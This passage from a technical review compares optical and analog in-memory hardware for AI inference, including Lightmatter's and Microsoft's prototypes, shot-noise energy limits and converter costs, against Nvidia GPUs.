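Free-space systems send light through lenses instead of waveguides. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft machine with a vertical line of 16 tiny LEDs whose brightness represents the activations. A cylindrical lens spreads the light of each LED into a horizontal line across a liquid-crystal panel. Each line crosses 16 patches of pixels, and the weight assigned to each patch sets the fraction of light it reflects. More lenses then collect the light from each column of patches onto one photodetector. A second panel handles negative weights, and an electronic circuit subtracts that panel's result from the first panel's.

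This layout uses the third dimension, so the light doesn't need thousands of waveguides on one surface. LEDs also make it easier to build. In a system that relies on interference, path lengths must match to a fraction of a wavelength, and the wavelength of green light is about half a micrometer. With LEDs, the paths need to match only well enough for the signals to arrive together, and at 2 gigahertz one signal cycle is 15 centimeters long. However, the weights change slowly because liquid crystals take time to turn.

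Another way to multiply, called homodyne detection, uses two beams of light, one carrying an activation as its amplitude a and the other a weight as its amplitude w. A splitter combines the beams so that one detector measures a power proportional to (a + w)² and a second detector measures a power proportional to (a − w)². The two squares differ by 4aw, so subtracting the detectors' currents gives a signal proportional to the product, with the correct sign. If the activations and weights arrive as streams of pulses, the detectors can add up the products over time.

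Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS*, used this method to reduce the number of modulators. N streams of activations and N streams of weights fan out and meet at N² detector pairs, so the number of modulators is proportional to N instead of N². The weights stream in like activations, which avoids slow rewriting, but each weight must pass through a fast converter every time it is used.

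Zhou and colleagues report 7-bit accuracy across 8 by 8 channels at 120 billion pulses per second, and 6-bit "statistical accuracy" across 256 by 100 channels at 20 to 128 billion. Their total of 1,000 to 6,000 TOPS comes from the larger array, while the 8 by 8 result amounts to about 15 TOPS. The system has only 64 transmitters, so the larger total probably combines measurements of different parts rather than giving the speed of the whole array running at once. They also used the hardware to benchmark Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion weights, and report that it generated accurate tokens.

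### What several wavelengths add

Light of different wavelengths can share a waveguide without mixing. Microring banks and the Heidelberg crossbar use this to keep the activations of one vector apart until a detector adds them. A processor can also send several vectors through the same weights at once, each on its own set of wavelengths. Meyer and colleagues calculate that a 32 by 32 array with four wavelength channels at 1 gigahertz would reach 8.2 TOPS, four times the throughput with one channel.

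A frequency comb, a light source that emits many evenly spaced wavelengths, can replace a row of separate lasers. The Heidelberg system uses one comb with a spacing of 485 gigahertz. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Xu and colleagues used a comb in 2021 for an optical accelerator that reached 11 trillion operations per second (TOPS).

Extra channels make better use of the weights and the chip's area. They do little to reduce the number of conversions per operation, because each additional vector still needs its own modulators, detectors and converters. With four channels, the chip does four times the arithmetic and roughly four times as many conversions.

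### Where an advantage could come from

The speed of light explains almost none of optical computing's potential advantage. According to McMahon, light in a silicon waveguide travels at about 0.4c, where c is the speed of light in a vacuum. Electrical signals travel at about 0.43c on a circuit board and 0.2c in a chip's wires, or 0.5c with careful design. Light in the waveguide is therefore at best about twice as fast as an ordinary on-chip signal. It crosses one centimeter in about 83 picoseconds, a small part of the 1,000-picosecond cycle at 1 gigahertz. Signal speed also affects only the delay before an answer, not energy use or the number of answers per second.

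McMahon lists eleven features of optics that could help and considers three most important: bandwidth, parallelism in space, and light's ability to pass through a system with almost no energy loss. Electronic chips run 10 to 100 times slower than their circuits would allow, mainly because they would otherwise overheat, so the low losses of optics could also permit higher speeds. Some of the other features address weaknesses of memory arrays. Light can fan out to more than a thousand places without the delay of charging a long wire, and it doesn't flow backward into the other inputs, as current in a crossbar can.

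McMahon estimates that a flat photonic chip can hold about a million components per square centimeter, compared with ten billion transistors for an electronic chip. The difference in useful arithmetic is smaller than this factor of 10,000, because one photonic component can perform a multiplication alone, whereas an 8-bit digital multiplier takes thousands of transistors. Heat also limits a digital chip to switching about 3% of its transistors in any cycle. But a photonic chip still has no inherent advantage in parallelism, and has to compensate by running faster, using more wavelengths or using the third dimension.

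Optical processors could in principle gain a great deal from using the third dimension. McMahon calculates that a flat device 5 centimeters on a side has about 10¹⁰ points that light can distinguish, and a cube of the same width about 10¹⁵. An electronic chip of that area would have 2.5 × 10¹¹ transistors. This is one reason he favors a free-space system with vectors of about 10,000 numbers that completes one matrix product every nanosecond. Such a machine would perform 10¹⁷ MACs per second, about 100 times the H200's peak without sparsity.

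Existing free-space prototypes are much slower than that. One from McMahon's group performs more than 500,000 multiplications in each pass of light, but he says its slow inputs and outputs keep its performance many orders of magnitude below that of an electronic processor. He expects optics to outperform electronics first where the input already arrives as light, as in a camera or a fiber link.

### How much light a multiplication needs

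Light arrives as separate photons at random times. If a detector receives N photons on average in each interval, the count varies from one interval to the next by about √N, a variation called shot noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N, or √N.

An 8-bit output has 256 levels. For the noise to be no larger than one level, the square root of the photon count at full scale must be at least 256, so the detector needs 256² = 65,536 photons. At 1,550 nanometers, the usual wavelength in telecommunications, a photon carries 1.28 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the output needs about 8.4 femtojoules of light.

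That amount does not depend on how many products the output adds up. McMahon also notes that the optical energy needed for a given signal-to-noise ratio stays the same whatever the length of the vectors. Layers in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, work with vectors of 12,288 numbers. Dividing 8.4 femtojoules by 12,288 products gives 0.68 attojoules (10⁻¹⁸ joules) per MAC, the energy of about five photons. The H200 uses about 710 femtojoules per MAC at its 8-bit peak, about a million times as much.

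Each extra bit of precision doubles the required signal-to-noise ratio and so quadruples the light needed. A 4-bit output needs 256 photons, or 33 attojoules, while a 10-bit output needs about a million, or 134 femtojoules. The growing use of 4-bit number formats therefore helps photonic hardware as well as digital chips.

The calculation counts only light that reaches a perfect detector. A real system loses light in splitters, modulators and connections to fibers, and its amplifiers add noise. Designs that subtract one column's output from another's get noise from both. If the plus and minus detectors each receive 65,536 photons, the noise in the difference is about 362 photons, so a smaller difference is hard to detect.

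The favorable scaling is also not unique to optics. McMahon points out that systems that detect each product optically and add the currents electronically can be about as efficient, and that purely electronic analog circuits also use little energy for long sums. Some of the saving therefore comes from analog addition, and only the rest comes from using light.

### Lightmatter's processor

Lightmatter, an American company, built the most complete photonic processor with published results. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes its four photonic cores, each with 128 by 128 weights, and two digital control chips in one package. Lightmatter's chief executive, Nicholas Harris, writes in the company post *A New Kind of Computer* that the package contains about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors.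 Each photonic component is sensitive to temperature, so dedicated circuits have to stabilize it.

The processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second with 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. Four arrays of 16,384 weights each would give almost exactly this rate at 500 megahertz, so it is probably the peak rate with every weight in use, like the figure in a GPU's datasheet. At 500 megahertz, the cores would run more slowly than an ordinary processor and use very little of the bandwidth of light.

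Dividing the rate by the total power gives 0.82 TOPS/W, or 2.4 picojoules per MAC. Light accounts for 2% of the power, or about 49 femtojoules per MAC, which is more than 700 times the shot-noise minimum for an 8-bit output that adds 128 products. Reducing the light to that minimum would barely change the total, because the electronics use the other 98%.

Dumé (2025) reports in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that each core measures 14 by 24.96 millimeters, including its analog circuits. That is about 21,000 square micrometers per weight, a thousand times as much as on IBM's phase-change chip. The team believes it could fit a 512 by 512 array on a single die. At the present density, that array would cover about 5,600 square millimeters, more than six times the area of the largest chip that standard lithography can print in one exposure,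 so the components would have to be much smaller.

#### A shared exponent and analog gain

Analog hardware works best with numbers in a narrow range, but the weights and activations of a neural network vary widely. To handle this variation, Lightmatter researchers described a number format in *Adaptive Block Floating-Point for Analog Deep Learning Hardware* (Basumallik, Bunandar and colleagues, 2022). The software splits each vector into blocks as long as the array is wide, divides each block by its largest absolute value so that every number lies between −1 and 1, and stores that largest value separately as a scale. These scales resemble the shared scales of NVFP4.

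Suppose a block has the weights 0.03, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 and the activations 2, 8, 4 and 6. The scales are 0.04 and 8. The hardware then multiplies 0.75, −0.25, 0.5 and 1 by 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 0.75 and adds the products, which gives 0.9375. Digital logic multiplies this by both scales to recover the correct answer, 0.3.

The output is harder to handle because, as Basumallik and colleagues calculate, the sum of 128 products of 8-bit numbers needs about 22 bits to represent exactly. A converter with far fewer bits has to drop the lowest ones. An analog chip loses more precision than a digital chip this way, because it rounds each block's result before adding the results together, while a digital chip can add up all the blocks before it rounds.

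Analog gain recovers part of the lost precision. Sums in real networks seldom approach the largest possible value, so the top few bits of the converter's range are usually unused. The processor amplifies the analog signal before conversion and divides the result by the same factor afterward. Each doubling of the gain captures one more low bit but loses one high bit, so any sum that exceeds the new range is cut off at the maximum.

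Basumallik and colleagues tested the format on six networks from MLPerf, a standard industry benchmark, using a model of analog noise. With blocks of 8 numbers, all six networks lost less than 1% of their original quality without any gain. With blocks of 128, the size that matches Lightmatter's cores, four stayed within that limit with suitable gain, and the other two needed fine-tuning. Larger blocks are more efficient because they need fewer conversions, but they make it harder to preserve accuracy.

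#### Accuracy on the actual chip

The results on hardware were good for images and poor for one language task. Liu and colleagues report that ResNet-18, an image classifier, kept 97.8% of its 32-bit accuracy on CIFAR-10 without retraining. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) lists the accuracy as 86.4%. For BERT-tiny, a very small language model, the same survey lists 83.2% on deciding whether film reviews were positive, but a score of only 12 on SQuAD, which tests answering questions about a text. According to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*, the processor achieved just under 30% of a conventional processor's accuracy on natural-language questions.

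Harris nevertheless writes in Lightmatter's post that the processor runs advanced networks with accuracy approaching that of 32-bit digital systems. The *Nature* paper makes the narrower claim of "near-electronic precision for many workloads". In *Photonic chips developed to improve computing speed and reduce power consumption* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), José Capmany, a photonics researcher at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, called the results very promising but not yet fully competitive for transformers, the type of network used in language models.

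Mario Chemnitz of the University of Jena, who was not involved in the work, told heise online that Lightmatter's processor was three times as fast as Nvidia's A100 GPU, ten times as efficient, and comparable in performance to the H100. The speed comparisons roughly fit the GPUs' rates for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, about 19.5 and 67 trillion operations per second. But neural networks normally run on the GPUs' much faster matrix units, which in the A100 reach 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, nearly five times Lightmatter's rate. Chemnitz also said that Lightmatter had not disclosed enough for a conclusive evaluation. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* lists the processor's efficiency in a table as 65.5 TOPS/W, which is 80 times too high because 65.5 TOPS is the processor's total rate.

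Lightmatter has since focused on optical connections between chips. Q.ANT, a German company that has installed photonic processors at two supercomputing centers, does not aim them at language-model inference either, according to Jon Peddie Research's *remember optical computing its here*.

### PACE

Lightelligence described its Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine (PACE) in the same issue of *Nature*. PACE has a 64 by 64 array of weights, more than 16,000 photonic components and an electronic control chip made in a 28-nanometer process. Liu and colleagues report a delay of 3 nanoseconds per cycle and an average accuracy of 7.61 bits.

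PACE was built to show low delay on optimization problems, not to run language models. In an Ising problem, each variable takes one of two values, and a weight for every pair of variables sets how strongly the two should be equal or different. The goal is to find the values that best fit these weights. PACE represents the 64 values as light or dark beams and multiplies them by the matrix of weights. As a Lightelligence executive explained to Dumé, the electronics then compare each result with an 8-bit threshold, which gives a new set of light or dark values, and the cycle repeats until the values settle. PACE deliberately adds noise, by adjusting the laser and the amplifiers, so that the search can escape poor solutions.

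Reports disagree on how fast PACE is. Dumé writes that it solves an Ising problem in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. Five nanoseconds is less than two cycles, so it is more likely the time for one step than for a complete search. The English press release on Nature Asia's *コンピューティング:光速で処理するチップ* (2025) gives the 500-fold reduction in delay relative to small circuits or single photonic components, not GPUs. Liu and colleagues, who work for the company, claim an advantage of two orders of magnitude over commercial GPUs. Even the lower figure would be impressive for problems that need an immediate answer, but it is weak evidence about training or serving a large model, where a GPU works on many inputs at once.

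*Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* lists PACE's efficiency as 2.38 TOPS/W, close to the H200's 2.8, but the two figures are for different operations because PACE's inputs have only one bit. An 8-bit activation would take eight passes, as it does in memory arrays that feed in one bit at a time, and PACE's efficiency would fall to about 0.3 TOPS/W.

### The Heidelberg processor

Meyer and colleagues report the errors of the much smaller 9 by 3 crossbar from Heidelberg in unusual detail. A single measurement of a matrix product was off by 19.4% on average. Averaging four measurements reduced this to 10.9%, as expected from random noise, such as amplifier noise. More averaging reduced the error to about 3%, at which point imperfectly set weights became the main cause.

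Meyer's group fine-tuned two image classifiers with simulated noise and then ran them on the chip. The smaller one recognized 98.1% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set with averaging and 91% without it. The larger one correctly classified 72.0% of 400 images from CIFAR-10. Running only its last layer digitally raised its accuracy by 6 percentage points. That layer adds up more partial results than any other, and systematic errors grow faster than random ones as the number of tiles increases.

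Loading all 27 weights takes 62 milliseconds, mostly because of the control electronics. The CIFAR-10 network has about 212,000 weights, so one pass through it takes at least 7,800 loads, or about eight minutes. Each load can be used for many images, and faster electronics would help, but a small array still depends heavily on rewriting its weights quickly.

The efficiency of 0.022 TOPS/W is based on a projected power of 2.5 watts, not a measured one. Converters and amplifiers account for most of that power. The figure also applies to single measurements, and averaging four measurements, as was done for the best accuracies, would reduce it to about 0.005 TOPS/W.

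### Microsoft's analog optical computer

Microsoft's machine reduces conversion in a different way, by keeping the signal analog for many steps. It runs equilibrium models, a type of network that applies the same layer again and again until its numbers stop changing. Kalinin and colleagues write each step as

s_{t+1} = α s_t + β W tanh(s_t) + b + x

Here s is the list of 16 values in the machine, W is the weight matrix, x is the input, b is a learned offset, and α and β are constants. Tanh squeezes each value to between −1 and 1. Light multiplies by W, and analog circuits do everything else and drive the LEDs for the next round. Each round takes about 20 nanoseconds. Noise does less harm than in an ordinary deep network, because each round pulls the values back toward the same final state.

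The current machine holds 256 weights. The researchers reached 4,096 by running 16 small models one after another. They trained the models on a digital simulation of the machine, and the 256-weight hardware gave the same answer as the simulation on 99.8% of images. But a digital computer performed the first and last layers. The 256-weight classifier's first layer alone has 12,544 weights, so the optical part held only about 2% of the network. The classifier needed about nine rounds, or 180 nanoseconds, but the researchers read the result over 6.4 microseconds to reduce noise.

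The machine also solved small optimization problems, including one with 41 variables about settling transactions between financial institutions. These results demonstrate the principle well, but an ordinary laptop could also solve problems of that size.

The headline efficiency of 500 TOPS/W is a projection for a machine with 100 million weights in 25 modules, running at 2 gigahertz and drawing 800 watts. Each module would hold 4 million weights, about 16,000 times as many as the prototype, and the LEDs would have to be ten times as fast as today's. Kalinin and colleagues compare the projection with 4.5 TOPS/W for the latest GPUs without sparsity, a fair digital baseline. The projection would not apply to an ordinary language model, which passes its numbers through many different layers instead of repeating one.

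### Efficiency beside the H200

The table puts these machines next to the H200's peak without sparsity, which includes external memory.

| Machine | Array | Precision | TOPS/W | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | digital | 8 bits | 2.8 | rated peak and maximum power |
| PACE | 64 × 64 | 1-bit inputs, 7.61-bit accuracy | 2.38 | published figure |
| LightIN | 4 × 4 | 6.22 bits | 1.07 | published energy per MAC |
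| Lightmatter | four of 128 × 128 | shared-exponent format | 0.82 | published rate and power |
| Heidelberg | 9 × 3 | 19.4% error per measurement | 0.022 | projected power |
| Homodyne processor | 256 × 100 | 6 bits | 330 | estimate with available packaging |
| Microsoft | 25 future modules | 8 bits | 500 | projection |

Lightmatter calls its operations 16-bit, so the H200's 16-bit rate would be the more suitable comparison. That rate is half the 8-bit one, or about 1.4 TOPS/W. The true precision is between 8 and 16 bits, because the format stores its scales and results in 16 bits but multiplies numbers with fewer bits. Lightmatter's processor is therefore between 1.7 and 3.4 times less efficient than the H200 at peak, and about 30 times slower than the H200's 8-bit rate. That is a respectable result for a first complete system with control chips from an older process, but it is not evidence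 of an energy saving.

Both figures above 100 TOPS/W depend on much larger or more tightly integrated machines. McMahon thinks optical processors for matrix-vector products probably need vectors of more than 10,000 numbers to save energy, because smaller arrays do too little arithmetic per conversion. A 10,000 by 10,000 array at the density of Lightmatter's cores would cover more than two square meters of chip.

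## The cost of converting between digital and analog signals

McMahon's case for very large arrays is based on the energy needed to convert between digital and analog signals. In analog in-memory designs, the converters usually use more energy than any other component.

### What the converters do

A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns the bits of an activation into a physical signal. For the 4-bit number 1011, which is 11 in decimal, it can switch on sources with strengths of 8, 2 and 1 and add their outputs. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) must find an unknown value, which is harder. Most memory arrays use a successive-approximation converter, which halves the range of possible values with each comparison. If a column's output is 11.3 on a scale from 0 to 16, the converter finds that it is above 8, below 12, above 10 and above 11, which gives the bits 1011. Each further bit takes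 another comparison.

Every tile needs converters because the circuits around it are digital. They add up partial results from several tiles, apply activation functions and store the activations until the next layer uses them. Passing analog values directly between layers would avoid these conversions, but noise would build up. Microsoft's optical computer can skip most conversions only because it applies the same layer repeatedly in a way that limits this buildup.

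### What each bit costs

Sun and colleagues estimate the energy of one analog-to-digital conversion as

E = (k₁b + k₂4ᵇ)V²

where b is the number of bits, V is the supply voltage, k₁ is 100 femtofarads and k₂ is 1 attofarad. The constants come from a fit to the most efficient published converters. At 0.9 volts, the formula gives these energies:

| Bits | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
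| 6 | 0.49 pJ | 0.003 pJ | 0.49 pJ |
| 8 | 0.65 pJ | 0.05 pJ | 0.70 pJ |
| 10 | 0.81 pJ | 0.85 pJ | 1.7 pJ |
| 12 | 0.97 pJ | 13.6 pJ | 14.6 pJ |
| 14 | 1.1 pJ | 217 pJ | 219 pJ |

The first term covers the comparisons and grows in proportion to the number of bits. The second covers reducing noise. One more bit halves the spacing between neighboring levels, so the random noise must also halve. The noise voltage on a capacitor falls only with the square root of its capacitance, so halving it takes a capacitor four times as large, which needs four times the energy to charge. Averaging repeated readings doesn't save energy, since it takes four readings to halve random noise, as the Heidelberg group found. Precision takes little energy up to about 8 bits. Beyond about 10 bits, noise is the limiting factor, and each extra bit takes nearly four times as much energy as the last.

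In *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design*, Andrulis, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a model to a large collection of published converters and also found that energy grows exponentially with effective bits. The energy per conversion is constant at low speeds but rises above a certain speed, which is lower for more precise converters. Published converters with the same precision and speed can differ in energy by orders of magnitude, so both models are better read as estimates of what a good converter can do. Houshmand and colleagues, who used the same formula as Sun's group, found three chips whose converters used about four times the energy it predicts.

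### Why designers want large arrays

An n by n tile performs n² MACs with about 2n conversions, so if a conversion takes the same energy in any tile, the conversion energy per MAC is proportional to 1/n.

Suppose each conversion takes 1 picojoule:

- A 64 by 64 tile performs 4,096 MACs with 128 conversions. The conversions take 128 picojoules, or 31 femtojoules per MAC.
- A 1,024 by 1,024 tile performs 1,048,576 MACs with 2,048 conversions. They take 2,048 picojoules, or about 2 femtojoules per MAC.

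The larger tile is 16 times as efficient. Both figures are far below the H200's roughly 710 femtojoules per MAC, although the H200 figure also includes the energy used by the GPU's memory. Researchers base most of the very large savings they project for analog and optical hardware on this calculation.

The saving from a larger tile assumes that the network fills it. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs needs 128 conversions whether the tile has 64 rows or 1,024, so the larger tile saves none. The saving also assumes that a converter serving 1,024 rows needs no more resources than one serving 64.

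### How many bits the output needs

The product of two 4-bit numbers can be as large as 15 × 15 = 225, which takes 8 bits. Adding 1,024 such products can take another 10 bits, so an exact result needs an 18-bit converter. By Sun's formula, each conversion would take about 56,000 picojoules. With 64 rows, an exact result needs 14 bits. If sums had to be exact, large tiles would use more conversion energy per MAC than small ones, because the energy of a conversion would grow with the square of the number of rows, while the number of MACs per conversion would grow only in proportion to the number of rows.

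In practice, designers accept some rounding. The largest possible sum grows in proportion to the number of rows, but a typical sum grows only with the square root of that number because positive and negative products largely cancel. Sun and colleagues assume that weights and activations are random and unrelated. With their constants, the required precision in bits is the number of bits in each activation plus half the base-2 logarithm of the number of rows. For 4-bit activations and 1,024 rows, that is 4 + 5 = 9 bits.

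The table applies this rule and Sun's energy formula to the two tiles. It counts only the ADCs and assumes that each weight, or each 4-bit slice of a weight, occupies one column.

| Numbers and required output | 64 rows | 1,024 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, rounded | 7 bits, 9 fJ per MAC | 9 bits, 0.9 fJ per MAC |
| 8-bit, rounded | 11 bits, 67 fJ per MAC | 13 bits, 54 fJ per MAC |
| 8-bit in 4-bit slices, rounded | 4 × 7 bits, 36 fJ per MAC | 4 × 9 bits, 3.7 fJ per MAC |
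| 4-bit, exact | 14 bits, 3,400 fJ per MAC | 18 bits, 54,000 fJ per MAC |

The large tile keeps most of its advantage with 4-bit numbers but loses nearly all of it with 8-bit numbers. Under the rounding rule, a tile with four times as many rows needs one more bit of resolution. Once noise limits the converter, that extra bit quadruples the energy of each conversion, which cancels the benefit of sharing the conversion among four times as many MACs.

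Bit slicing avoids the converters that use the most energy but needs more conversions. Splitting both 8-bit numbers in half takes four conversions instead of one, and splitting them into single bits would take 64. In the table, four coarse conversions still use much less energy than one fine conversion, but they are less accurate because recombining the slices magnifies the rounding error of the upper ones.

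In *SMART-AIMC*, Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026) show how much conversion precision matters for language models. They simulated capacitor tiles with 512 rows that process 8-bit numbers in 4-bit slices and can switch between 9-bit and 12-bit conversion. An exact sum would need 17 bits. With ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word) of 5.47 and an average accuracy of 66.6% on seven tests. With enough 12-bit conversions to cover only two of the seven weight matrices in each layer, perplexity rose to 7.01 and accuracy fell to 59.9%. With 12-bit conversion for 80% of the work, both scores were close to the ordinary 8-bit results, at 5.57 and 65.8%.

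To get these results, Chen and colleagues estimated how much rounding in each output channel would harm the model's predictions, grouped the sensitive channels together and gave them the finer converters. Assigning the same number of 12-bit conversions at random raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity to 11.94. A successive-approximation converter can switch precision easily because it can stop after fewer comparisons.

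Lightmatter's processor amplifies the sums before conversion, which makes better use of the converter's levels, but Chen and colleagues exclude amplification because it also adds analog noise. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) proposes choosing the number of bits by the total error of the computation instead of the converter's rounding error alone. A converter wastes energy if it resolves differences smaller than the noise already in the sum.

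Andrulis and colleagues tested the trade-off on RAELLA, an analog accelerator design. Four versions added up to 128, 512, 2,048 or 8,192 values and read the sums with 6, 7, 8 or 9 bits, respectively. On a large layer of the image classifier ResNet18, longer sums reduced the converters' energy use. A small layer had too few values to fill the longer sums, so the finer converters only increased energy use. The two middle versions used the least energy over the whole network. The best array size therefore depends on the network and is not simply the largest a factory can make.

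### Analog against digital in-memory designs

Digital in-memory computing needs no converters, but it uses logic gates to multiply and a tree of adders to sum each column. The number of adders grows with the array, so the energy per MAC stays about the same at any size. In an analog array, the converters at the edges use a large fixed amount of energy, so the energy per MAC falls as the array grows. Analog's advantage therefore depends on the array size at which it becomes more efficient than digital, and on whether real networks can use arrays larger than that.

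In 2023, Houshmand, Sun and Verhelst compared four published designs with 4-bit weights and activations, made in 22- or 28-nanometer processes. They modeled the energy used by the cells, adders and converters, scaled the designs to the same total memory, and used a program to find the best way to run four small networks on each. The model's efficiency estimates were within 15% of the reported values for most chips.

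Large analog arrays performed best on ResNet8, an image classifier whose layers have long sums and use each weight at many positions in the image. DS-CNN and MobileNet have many layers with short sums, which leave most of a large array idle. Many small arrays did better on these networks, although they had to fetch activations and store partial results more often. A fourth network consists only of fully connected layers, which use each weight once per input. Its long sums suit large analog arrays, but rewriting the weights cancelled much of the benefit.

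The group's 2024 study compared analog and digital designs directly at 8 bits, with arrays from 32 by 32 to 1,024 by 1,024 cells. Sun and colleagues checked their model against three analog and four digital chips. With the array full and the weights never changing, digital designs had higher peak efficiency for arrays up to 64 by 64, and analog designs had higher peak efficiency for larger ones. The analog design's efficiency improved about tenfold from the smallest array to the largest. Digital designs always performed more operations per second per square millimeter, because larger analog arrays need slower, larger converters.

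The results changed when Sun's group included the memory around the array and ran four complete networks. In the smallest arrays, the memory at least halved the peak efficiency. Averaged over the four networks, analog and digital designs used about the same energy, and digital designs were still faster for their area. These were small networks for sensors and other low-power devices. Language models have layers wide enough to fill much larger arrays, which could favor analog. But 28 nanometers is an old process by data center standards, and newer processes help digital designs more. The 8-bit result therefore doesn't show a general advantage for analog, but it doesn't rule one out for wide layers that reuse their weights.

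SMART-AIMC deals with that case. For the weight matrices of Llama-2-7B, Chen and colleagues calculate 16.93 TOPS/W with the setting that nearly preserved accuracy, compared with 2.42 TOPS/W for an 8-bit digital engine with the same surrounding memory and connections. The analog design therefore uses about 118 femtojoules per MAC instead of 826, or 6.99 times less energy. These figures include memory traffic and communication, so they are much more informative than the peak efficiency of an array alone.

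These results also come from simulations, and two of the three researchers work for EnCharge AI. The calculation covers a prompt of 2,048 tokens, so the chip can use each weight 2,048 times after fetching it, and it leaves out the parts of attention that run on digital circuits. It is little guide to decode, where that reuse disappears. The baseline is an 8-bit digital engine, although current GPUs can use 4-bit formats. Shorter numbers would save energy in both designs, because a digital multiplication would use about a quarter of the energy and the analog tile would need one conversion instead of four. A sevenfold gain on long prompts is therefore plausible, but no one has yet measured it on a chip.

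### Optical Transformers

McMahon's group at Cornell made the most ambitious version of the argument for large arrays. In *Optical Transformers*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023) asked how much energy optical hardware could save on transformers, whose layers are much wider than those of earlier networks.

Their experiment used the screen of a 2016 Google Pixel phone to display activations and a liquid-crystal panel to dim each pixel according to a weight. A camera recorded the light, and a computer added up the pixel values. The equipment was too slow and small to run a whole transformer, so the researchers took about 10,000 sums from each of several parts of a small language model. For the longest sums, they kept only the 400 largest weights. They also averaged repeated measurements to remove random noise, so the results show the machine's systematic errors but not how well it would work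 at full speed. The experiment did not demonstrate an energy advantage.

When the researchers simulated complete models with these errors, predictions remained close to those of the digital versions. They then simulated photon noise in models whose width d, the number of values representing each token, ranged from 192 to 1,536. The light needed per MAC fell almost in proportion to 1/d, as the shot-noise calculation predicts. In a separate test, a model of width 768 worked well with 5-bit inputs and 7-bit outputs, but clearly worse with 5-bit outputs. Seven bits is fewer than the 9 that proved too coarse in SMART-AIMC, but the comparison isn't direct because Anderson's models were trained with rounding included and the simulation fitted the output levels to the values that actually occurred.

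To estimate energy, Anderson and colleagues consider n tokens, each with d activations, and a matrix of d by k weights:

E = (nd + dk)E_load + nkE_det + ndkE_optical

E_load is the energy to fetch a number from memory, convert it and put it onto a beam. E_det is the energy to detect, convert and store an output, and E_optical is the light needed for one MAC. The product takes ndk MACs, but the electronics handle only nd + dk inputs and nk outputs. If the weights stay in place, dk drops out as well. Dividing what remains by ndk gives an electronic cost per MAC of

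E_load/k + E_det/d

so each conversion serves an entire row or column, as in the tile with n² MACs.

The assumed electronics are not especially energy-efficient. A 5-bit DAC uses 10 picojoules per number, a 7-bit ADC 3.17, an amplifier 2.4 and each 8-bit memory access 2.4. Loading an input therefore takes about 12.4 picojoules and reading an output about 8. If d and k are both 10,000, the electronics use about 2 femtojoules per MAC, and the light adds well under 1%. Anderson and colleagues assume 300 femtojoules per MAC for Nvidia's A100 GPU, almost 150 times as much. Their fuller estimate, which includes the energy-intensive data traffic of attention, gives optics an advantage of about 140 times for a model with 530 billion weights. For a hypothetical model with 4 quadrillion weights and a width of 655,360, they project an advantage of about 8,500 times.

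The comparison is not unfair to the GPU, since 300 femtojoules is less than half of the H200's figure at its 8-bit peak. The projections depend instead on the optical machine:

- The machine loads its weights once and keeps them forever. One large layer of the 530-billion-weight model would fill 168 optical cores with 10 million weights each. A layer of the 4-quadrillion-weight model would fill 170,000.
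- Each core completes a matrix-vector product every 0.1 nanoseconds. Lightmatter's cores hold 16,384 weights, about 600 times fewer, and probably run about 20 times more slowly.
- Holding a weight in place takes almost no power.

The first assumption matters because a machine with too few cores must load the weights in pieces and convert the same inputs again for each piece. When the estimate was repeated with capacity fixed at 100 million weights, the optical advantage grew with model size only up to a point and then shrank.

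The power for holding weights has little effect on the projected 100-fold advantage but a large effect on the projection of over 8,000-fold. Anderson and colleagues put the energy for this at 0.002 femtojoules per MAC, based on a 2-watt panel with 10 million pixels, but at 10 gigahertz those numbers give 0.02 femtojoules. Elsewhere they assume 5.6 microwatts per weight, which comes to 0.56 femtojoules. With the simplified formula above, the advantage for the largest model would be about 9,000-fold at 0.002 femtojoules, 6,000-fold at 0.02 and 500-fold at 0.56. The larger projection is therefore uncertain even if someone could build the machine.

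The 100-fold projection has a sounder basis, because it uses the converter energies of existing components and the width of an existing model. But the researchers say that building a machine that is large, fast and efficient at once is an open challenge, and no photonic processor with published results comes close to the required combination of size, speed and efficiency.

### LightMat-HP

*LightMat-HP* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent photonic processor that has small arrays and aims for higher precision. The prototype multiplies two numbers by passing light through two modulators in a row, one for each number. Its converters were precise, with 14 bits at the input and 12 at the output, so most of the error came from the optics and other electronics. The average error was 7.8% of the correct result with 3-bit numbers and 16.3% with 7-bit numbers. The researchers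 concluded that the optics should handle no more than 5 bits at a time.

LightMat-HP therefore combines a shared exponent, similar to Lightmatter's, with bit slicing. It gives each number 10 bits besides the exponent, splits them into two 5-bit slices and adds up the four partial products digitally. This worked on the prototype, where the relative error of a matrix product fell as the matrices grew, because random errors partly averaged out. But each multiplication now requires four optical multiplications and their accompanying conversions.

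Gong and colleagues then simulated a full LightMat-HP system with 100 photonic units. For matrices of 1,024 by 1,024, it performed 39.14 billion operations per second per watt, compared with 39.41 billion for Nvidia's RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card from 2021. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists energy efficiency among the measures on which LightMat-HP outperforms a GPU. The system did have lower delay than the GPU, especially on small matrices, where starting a task on a GPU takes a large share of the time. In the simulation, it was also more efficient than the GPU when it had more than 100 units, provided that memory bandwidth grew with them. But the matrices contained 32-bit numbers, and GPUs are far more efficient with the shorter formats that neural networks normally use.

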